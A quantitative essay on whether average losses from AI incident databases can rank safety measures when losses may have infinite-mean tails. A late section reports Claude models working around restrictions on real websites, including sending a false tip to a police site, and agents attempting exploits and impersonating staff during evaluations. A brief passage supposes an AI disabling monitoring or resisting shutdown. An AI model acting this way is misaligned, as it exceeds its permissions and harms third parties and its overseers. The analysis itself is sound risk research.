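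They also warn that pooling breaks down when one loss can dwarf all the others, because each new policy then adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium. This matches the diversification theorem, under which spreading exposure over independent infinite-mean Pareto losses increases risk. However, much of their evidence concerns losses that happen together, with three companies supplying the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $30 million. If all the firms rely on one model and fail together, the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. Pooling fails in the second case, even though the expected loss is $10 million in both. Insurers' difficulty pooling AI risk is therefore weak evidence that the losses have an infinite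 mean.

### Models that start without loss data

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, asks whether a sudden change in an AI system's behaviour could itself produce heavy-tailed losses. In the model, a control parameter a, which might represent computing power or the intensity of attacks, fluctuates around a threshold c. The loss is zero unless a exceeds c, at which point the system jumps to a new state and the loss depends on how far the state has moved. Perrier concludes that the losses have a Pareto-like tail if the new state follows a power law in a − c.

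The result depends on the loss growing without limit as the parameter a approaches the threshold c from above. If the loss is (a − c)^(−q), it exceeds y only when a is above c by less than y^(−1/q). The probability of that is roughly proportional to y^(−1/q), so the tail index is 1/q and the mean is infinite when q is 1 or more. But this requires a system that has barely crossed the threshold to do far more damage than one well past it, which is hard to believe of AI.

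In Perrier's main example, by contrast, the new state is proportional to the square root of a − c, so the loss is small just past the threshold and becomes large only when the parameter a is large. If the loss is the square of the state, it is proportional to a − c and has the same tail index as a. The analyst must therefore assume a heavy tail in the parameter to get one in the losses. As stated, the theorem also conflicts with a Pareto tail, because the probability of exceeding y approaches the probability of crossing the threshold instead of falling towards zero. The model contains no data, and it leaves the tail of AI losses as uncertain as before.

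Perrier's other 2025 paper, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, takes a more practical approach. It divides a process into stages, such as forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Each stage has its own distribution of costs or delays, which the analyst replaces wherever AI takes over the work. A simulation then combines the stages, accounting for how a failure in one affects the next.

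Because there is little data on AI losses, Perrier suggests borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a similar technology. For a warehouse robot, the analyst could start from records of older machines and add a small probability ε of an extreme failure, with losses that follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ. Experts choose ε and ξ. The mean is infinite if they set ξ at 1 or more, however small ε is, and finite otherwise. An agency that ranked safety measures by the expected loss from such a model would therefore be relying on the experts' judgement about ξ.

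The simulation wouldn't reveal this, because any finite number of runs has a finite average. With ε at 0.1%, ten thousand runs contain only about ten extreme failures. Perrier instead proposes starting from the distribution for the older technology and updating it as data arrive. In the example, that distribution is a Weibull, which always has a finite mean, so the model rules out an infinite mean from the start. Scenario models are still useful for studying how failures spread, and an agency can test whether its ranking changes when ξ moves from 0.8 to 1.2.

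### What could make the tail heavy or keep it light

When many firms share one model, a flaw in it can cause a very large loss, but this alone doesn't produce a power law. If the flaw disables every customer of one provider, the loss can't exceed what those customers have at stake. A power law could arise if the number of users varies enormously between AI tools. Chen and Wang note that firm sizes follow a power law with an index of about 1. If the number of users per AI tool follows a similar power law, and a flaw in any tool harms all of its users equally, losses would also have an index close to 1, up to the loss from a flaw in the largest tool.

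Cascades can produce heavier-tailed losses. Suppose each compromised agent compromises R others on average. When R is below 1, the average total is 1/(1 − R), which is 10 agents for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99. A power-law tail with an index of 0.5, which has an infinite mean, appears only when R is exactly 1 and the supply of agents is unlimited. But when R is 0.99, the totals follow nearly the same power law up to about ten thousand agents, beyond which their probability falls much faster. An analyst could therefore infer an infinite mean from a record of moderate cascades when the true mean is 100 agents. When R is above 1, a cascade can spread to a large share of the agents it can reach, and the number of reachable agents limits the total.

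Trout and colleagues describe malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another, but so far these attacks have only been shown in demonstrations. They report no major loss from such an attack and credit rapid patching with reducing the danger. Many developers also keep a backup model from another provider, which helps when a model goes offline but helps less when it keeps running and produces plausible errors that nobody notices.

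For harm that copies itself, the tail depends on a race between growth and containment. Suppose the harm grows at a constant rate g, and in each hour responders have the same chance of stopping it, whatever its size. If they stop it at an average rate h, the final size follows a power law with

α = h/g.

The mean loss is infinite if containment takes, on average, at least 1.44 times as long as the harm takes to double. For example, if the harm doubles every day, an average containment time of one day gives a tail exponent α of 1.44 and a finite mean, while an average of two days gives an α of 0.72 and an infinite mean.

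Faster containment therefore changes the tail index, which neither A (preventing 40% of events) nor B (halving every loss) can do. When containment takes two days on average, about one event in 146 grows to more than a thousand times its initial size. Either A or B would cut that to about one in 240, while containing events in one day on average would cut it to about one in 21,000.

The assumption that responders are equally likely to stop large and small harms is doubtful. Henderson and colleagues argue that the power law may be too pessimistic, citing the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, when companies that it hadn't reached began switching off their computers as news of it spread. If the chance of stopping the harm rises in proportion to its size, the tail becomes exponential and the mean is finite at any growth rate. An AI system that disabled monitoring or resisted shutdown would instead make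 the tail heavier, because the harm would become harder to stop as it grew.

Limits on exposure, such as letting an agent spend only $10,000 or reach only ten accounts, cap the direct damage it can do, although many agents can still fail together. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers now commonly cap AI cover at tens of millions of dollars and exclude failures of the underlying models, which protects the insurers but leaves the loss to society unchanged. Trout and colleagues add that today's technical defences mostly protect single organisations, and they propose circuit breakers that could halt whole populations of agents, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

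Of these mechanisms, harm that copies itself faster than people can contain it is the most plausible source of a tail index below 1, at least until it runs out of systems to reach. It is also one of the few that developers can study without waiting for a catastrophe. They can use exercises and small incidents to measure how fast harm spreads through a network of agents and how long people take to stop it. They would learn more about the tail by comparing the two than by fitting a distribution to a few dozen lawsuits and outages.

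## Whether averages from past AI incidents can rank safety measures

Average past losses can be used to rank safety measures for frequent harms of limited size, such as car crashes, but not for hazards that could be catastrophic. An agency that cannot estimate the tail of AI losses therefore cannot rely on funding whatever would most reduce the average recorded loss. This is partly because AI incident records contain few losses, but even a perfect record would not solve the problem if the mean is infinite. With a tail index of 0.8, if one hazard causes losses twice as large as another, averages rank the two in the wrong order more than a fifth of the time, however long the record.

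### What the databases hold

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harms and near misses, mostly from the news, and groups reports of the same event into one incident. Its incident numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify these incidents by cause, type and severity, and covers 1,600 of them, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

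The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 18,935 entries by 10 November 2026, because software compiles it from the news. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Two recent examples are a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre components.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC repository. After removing duplicates and reports without actual harm, they were left with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026.

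Few entries give a cost, though nobody appears to have counted how many. Of the five newest incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November, only one included a dollar figure. In that case, prosecutors in Taiwan accused a romance-scam ring of using voice-changing software to take at least $28.3 million from more than 20,000 people. An analyst could treat this as one loss of $28.3 million or as 20,000 losses of about $1,400 each, and the average loss would depend heavily on that choice.

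The sum given in an incident entry may also not be a loss. The OECD lists a case in which a man used ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid, but that figure is the size of the fake bid, not the amount investors lost.

Other sources do not fill the gap. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, conclude that nobody knows the financial impact of AI incidents because nobody measures it consistently. Trout and colleagues add that many lawsuits end in private settlements, often months or years after the event. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Half belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed.

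### Averaging severity scores

With so few dollar figures, an agency might average severity scores instead. The tracker scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of several categories of harm. MIT FutureTech gave a version of this scale to experts who were forecasting AI risks. Two of its ten categories show the problem:

| Score | Direct financial loss | Physical harm |
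|---|---|---|
| 1 | under $10,000 | none, or minor injuries |
| 2 | $10,000 to $1 million | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths |
| 3 | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 casualties |
| 4 | $100 million to $10 billion | mass casualties, up to 1 million |
| 5 | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |

Suppose one hazard has caused ten incidents that each score 3 for financial loss, and another hazard has caused nine that score 2 and one that scores 5. The first hazard has the higher average score, 3 compared with 2.3, but its average loss is at most $100 million, while the second's is at least $10 billion.

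Averaging severity scores is misleading because each step up the scale multiplies the loss by roughly a hundred. Averaging the scores is therefore like averaging the logarithms of the losses, which gives the geometric mean. For a Pareto loss with tail index α, the geometric mean is e^(1/α) times the minimum loss, or 3.5 times for α = 0.8 and 1.9 times for α = 1.5. It is finite for every tail index, so an average severity score can converge as incidents accumulate even when the expected loss is infinite.

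Converting each score into dollars before averaging would help only a little, because the top of most bands is a hundred times the bottom and the highest band has no upper limit. Comparing scores across categories is even less reliable, because a score of 4 covers both a loss of $100 million and the deaths of up to a million people. At the usual $10 million per life, a million deaths would count as $10 trillion. Mylius (2025), who introduced the tool behind the tracker in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explicitly makes no claim that equal scores in different categories are equally bad.

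The scores are uncertain too. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity score one or two points away from the one a person would give. On the financial scale, a two-point error can mean a ten-thousandfold error in dollars. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers scored ten incidents independently. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, though that is a low standard.

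### How reporting selects cases

An incident reaches the AI Incident Database only after a journalist notices it and, usually, someone submits it. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, says in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) that the growth in reports partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Editors' work also affects the numbers. Atherton (2026) describes 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, some of them from older reporting, including a cluster from Kosovo.

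Suppose AI causes 1,000 losses of $10,000 and ten losses of $10 million in a year. If the press reports 1% of the small losses and all the large ones, the database contains ten of each. The recorded losses average about $5 million, while the true average is about $109,000. Yet the recorded total, $100.1 million, is close to the true total of $110 million. An agency that knows that all the large losses are recorded should compare yearly totals rather than averages per incident.

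Yearly totals leave out harms that never make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records favour acute and legally visible events. Subtle persuasion or dependence on a chatbot may build up over months without any single event to report. Press coverage is uneven in aviation too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while such accidents became less frequent.

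Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that affect incident counts: how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use causes harm. They tested the distinction on US conversations in which someone sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

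The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025. But Mengesha and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use that harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations of this kind rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, so the fall is far from certain.

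The same case shows how one or two entries can make up most of a total. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated that the twelve incidents from 2025 caused between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of these cases came from a statement by OpenAI about its users and a survey of harmful chatbot personas, neither of which was a single event.

### What an infinite mean does to an average

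Even with all these problems solved and every loss recorded accurately, the average would never settle on a value if the mean is infinite, as Chen and Wang note.

When α is below 1, the total of n Pareto losses grows at the same rate as the typical largest loss, n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives an average that grows roughly as

n^(1/α − 1).

At α = 0.8, the exponent is 0.25, so a record with 100 times as many events has an average about 3.2 times as high, even if the hazard has not become more dangerous.

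The largest loss also remains a substantial part of the total. In a long record, the average number of other losses larger than a fraction x of the largest is x^(−α) − 1. The area under this curve from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the other losses' combined size as a multiple of the largest, which is 1/(1 − α) − 1. Adding the largest loss itself gives

average of (total/largest loss) = 1/(1 − α).

The total is therefore on average five times the largest loss at α = 0.8 and twice the largest loss at α = 0.5, whether the record contains a thousand events or a billion. If the mean were finite, the largest loss would make up a smaller and smaller share of the total as the record grew.

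If losses have a ceiling, the average of past losses will eventually settle near the true mean, but this can take a very large number of events. Suppose α is 0.8, the minimum loss is $1 million and the ceiling is $500 trillion, roughly the world's wealth. The mean is then about $271 million. A record of 1,828 events, the highest number in the AI Incident Database, would typically have an average of around $35 million. An agency would need about nine million events to expect one loss at the ceiling.

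### The chance of ranking two hazards wrongly

Even a growing average might be useful for ranking hazards if the more dangerous hazard always had the higher average. Suppose two independent hazards have the same tail index and the same number of events, but one causes losses c times as large. The percentages that follow show how often its average is the higher of the two. They are original calculations, not published results.

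1. Divide the total of n losses by n^(1/α). When α is below 1, the result does not approach a fixed number as n grows. It still varies from record to record, following a stable distribution. Write S for the result from the less dangerous hazard and cS′ for the result from the other, where S and S′ are independent and have the same distribution.

2. The averages are in the right order when cS′ is larger than S, or equivalently when S/S′ is less than c. The number of events has dropped out of the comparison, so a longer record does not help.

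3. Let R = (S/S′)^α. From the known moments of stable variables, the average of R^s for any s between −1 and 1 is

   sin(παs)/(α sin πs),

   with the value 1 at s = 0. The probability density that has these moments is

   sin(πα)/[πα(r² + 2r cos πα + 1)].

4. The averages are in the right order when R is less than c^α. The area under the density from 0 to c^α gives the chance of this:

   [arctan((c^α + cos πα)/sin πα) − π/2 + πα]/(πα).

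At α = 0.5, the stable distribution is the Lévy distribution, and S behaves like 1/Z², where Z follows a normal distribution. The ratio S/S′ is then the square of the ratio of two independent normal variables, so the chance of the right order has a simple formula, (2/π) × arctan(√c). For c = 10, this is 80.5%.

| Tail index | Losses 2 times as large | 10 times as large | 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
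| 0.5 | 60.8% | 80.5% | 93.7% |
| 0.7 | 69.9% | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 77.6% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(Chance that the averages are in the right order, in the limit of a very long record.)

Averages rank two hazards reasonably well when one's losses are a hundred times as large as the other's, but badly when they are only twice as large. A twofold difference could easily decide which of two proposals an agency funds.

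Comparing averages is even less reliable when one hazard has many more recorded events than another. Suppose two hazards have the same loss distribution, with α = 0.8, but one is older and has 100 times as many recorded events. If both records are long, the newer hazard will have the lower average about 87% of the time, so an agency could easily conclude that it is safer.

If the tail indices differ, the hazard with the heavier tail will eventually have the higher average, but this can take thousands of events. Suppose hazard H has α = 0.8 and a minimum loss of $1 million, while hazard K has α = 1.5 and a minimum loss of $20 million, which gives K a mean of $60 million. It would typically take around 14,000 events for H's average to overtake K's. Until then, H would usually look like the smaller problem, even though its mean is infinite.

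The same difficulty affects trials of safety measures. Suppose an agency tries measure A, which prevents 40% of events, in one region, and measure B, which halves every loss, in a similar region with its own independent events. At α = 0.8, B leaves the smaller total in only about 53% of such trials, little better than chance, however long they run. Comparing the measures on the same events would raise the figure to 72%, but an agency can rarely observe what a different measure would have done.

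### Events that have not happened yet

An average can also mislead when every loss has a finite mean, because it leaves out kinds of event that have never occurred. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that they have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who uses only observed events may still happen to think of an imagined one, with some probability π. If that event has a yearly rate λ and a mean loss ξ, the analyst underestimates the expected yearly loss by an average of

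(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

For example, an AI-assisted attack that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $100 billion adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. If an analyst has a 20% chance of considering such an attack, their estimate will omit an average of $80 million a year.

This result is almost simple arithmetic, since leaving positive amounts out of a sum always makes it smaller. It also compares the analyst's estimate with those of scenario writers, who could overestimate both the rate and the loss, rather than with the true value. But averaging a record without catastrophes does underestimate their expected loss, because it counts that loss as zero even though catastrophes can happen.

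A record without catastrophes limits how frequent they can be. If events occur independently at a steady rate, seeing none in T years rules out a rate above about 3/T with 95% confidence. Ten years without a catastrophe would still allow an average of one every three or four years. At $100 billion each, the expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $30 billion a year.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) made a similar point about testing in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. With random testing, a company must drive a self-driving car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it fails less than once per 100 million miles.

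### Systems that keep changing

The systems that caused past incidents may differ from those an agency needs to protect people from. According to Booth, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems named most often in the AI Incident Database before 2023. Since then, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than all three combined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that the share of incidents resulting from a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose.

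An agency that based its priorities on the average of all incidents up to 2022 would have prepared for the wrong problems. Collecting more old incidents would only have given it a more precise average for systems that people were abandoning.

The agency could keep only recent incidents, but a shorter record gives a noisier average. With a finite variance, keeping a quarter of the events doubles the standard error. With an infinite mean, it also lowers the typical average, by about 29% at α = 0.8. An agency that discards old incidents because AI has changed may therefore see a lower average even if the hazard is no milder.

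*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* matches 10,036 of 10,037 past cyber incidents to types of loss that AI agents could cause, but does not use how often those incidents occurred to estimate how often agents will cause such losses.

### Where averages work

A good record can be used to estimate how much safer a system is than the alternative, as Waymo has done for its driverless taxis. By the time of the company's September 2026 figures, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, 2026). Waymo calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

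These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026. With 185 crashes, chance alone makes Waymo's rate uncertain by about 14% in either direction, far too little to explain an 82% difference. The comparison with human drivers is a larger source of doubt because it depends on matching the roads and conditions. But TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study, covering about 50 million miles, that also found a large reduction, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

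The number of miles driven matters as much as the number of crashes. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. A database of news reports would have shown only the increase in crashes.

Averages work here because injury crashes are frequent, each crash can hurt only a limited number of people, and the company knows how far its cars have driven. They would work less well for deaths. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. The record is also almost no help in estimating the risk of a software flaw or cyberattack that makes thousands of cars fail together. Such an event would not depend on how far each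 car had driven, and its losses could exceed those of every crash so far.

### Rates, medians, causes and near misses

Some statistics remain reliable even when the average loss does not. An event rate depends only on how many events occur, so the size of the losses doesn't affect its precision. With 100 independent events, the estimated rate is accurate to within about 20%.

The median loss in a sample also converges as the sample grows, whatever the tail index. If two hazards both have α = 0.8 and one has losses twice as large as the other, the medians of 100 events from each would rank them correctly more than 99.9% of the time, while averages over a billion events from each would do so only about 78% of the time.

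However, a median describes a typical loss, and the hazard with the larger typical loss may not have the heavier tail. With α = 1.5 and a minimum loss of $2 million, the median is about $3.2 million. With α = 0.8 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the median is lower, at about $2.4 million, but the mean is infinite.

Mengesha and colleagues defend two other uses of incident data. Recorded harm is a lower bound on actual harm, apart from errors and duplicates. Trends can also be more reliable than levels, because a bias that stays the same cancels out when we compare two years. If the press covers 5% of incidents in both years, a doubling of reports means a doubling of incidents. But press interest in AI has changed, so an agency would have to check that the share of incidents covered stayed the same before relying on a trend.

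Studying individual incidents can also reveal their causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, whereas developers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. A developer's records might show that an agent misunderstood an instruction or had access it did not need. Fixing that fault may be worthwhile even if nobody can estimate the expected loss.

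Near misses add more evidence because they are more common than disasters. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. The finished version fell about once in 110,000 attempts, and earlier versions fell more often. The researchers learned which starting positions tended to make the earlier versions fall, and used this to find a failure of the finished version in about 3,100 times fewer attempts than random testing. The method works only if the better system's failures are related to those of weaker systems, so it could miss a danger that appears only with greater capability.

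### What a cheap incident says about the tail

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, where it ended up as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

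The AI Incident Database lists a similar case from late October. During evaluations run by Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safety, agents attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff.

Adding these incidents to a record with losses near zero would lower the average loss, making it look as if AI had become safer. They would not affect an estimate of the tail index, which uses only the largest losses. The harm from the false tip depended on where Claude sent it and how the police handled it, and a model equally willing to work around a restriction could do far more damage on a hospital network.

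Other details of the Philadelphia case are more useful than its cost for understanding the tail. Nobody detected and reported the false tip for two months. If harm that copies itself took two months on average to contain, regardless of its size, the mean loss would be infinite if the harm doubled about every six weeks or faster. People had little reason to hurry over a single false tip, and they would probably notice a spreading attack sooner. Still, an agency that wants to learn about catastrophes from small incidents should record how long each one went unnoticed and what limited the damage.

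### Which priorities the records can justify

Incident records can justify choosing one measure over another when both prevent the same kind of event. Suppose one way of screening customers stops 50% of attempted misuse and another stops 40%. If an agency tests each against 400 attempts, the difference will be nearly three standard errors. If neither method is better at stopping large events than small ones, the first leaves a lower chance of a loss above any given size, whatever the tail index.

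The agency can also use the records to justify priorities among frequent harms with limited losses, if it knows how much people use each system. A city could compare two fleets of driverless taxis by injury crashes per mile. A bank could compare two payment agents by their average error if neither could spend more than $10,000 at a time and errors by one customer's agent did not spread to others.

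Averages from past AI incidents cannot show whether A or B is the better measure when the mean loss may be infinite. If an agency applied each measure to the recorded losses, B would save more on average whatever the record contained. This would be true even at α = 0.5, where losses are less likely to exceed any given threshold under A than under B.

Records are also biased against measures that reduce only the largest losses, such as measure D, which removes a tenth of any portion of a loss that exceeds $1 billion. With α = 0.8 and a minimum loss of $1 million, about two thirds of records of 100 events contain no loss above $1 billion. An agency with one of those records would value D at zero, even though D would save an average of $25.5 million per event if losses were capped at the world's wealth.

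For the same reason, an average of past AI incidents cannot justify putting deepfake scams ahead of AI-assisted pandemics. Incident records include scams but no AI-assisted pandemics, which is good evidence that scams are more frequent. An agency could reasonably fund protection against scams because they are already hurting many people. To decide whether that protection should come before work on pandemics, it would need to estimate how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is and how many people it could kill, and an average of past incidents contains neither number.
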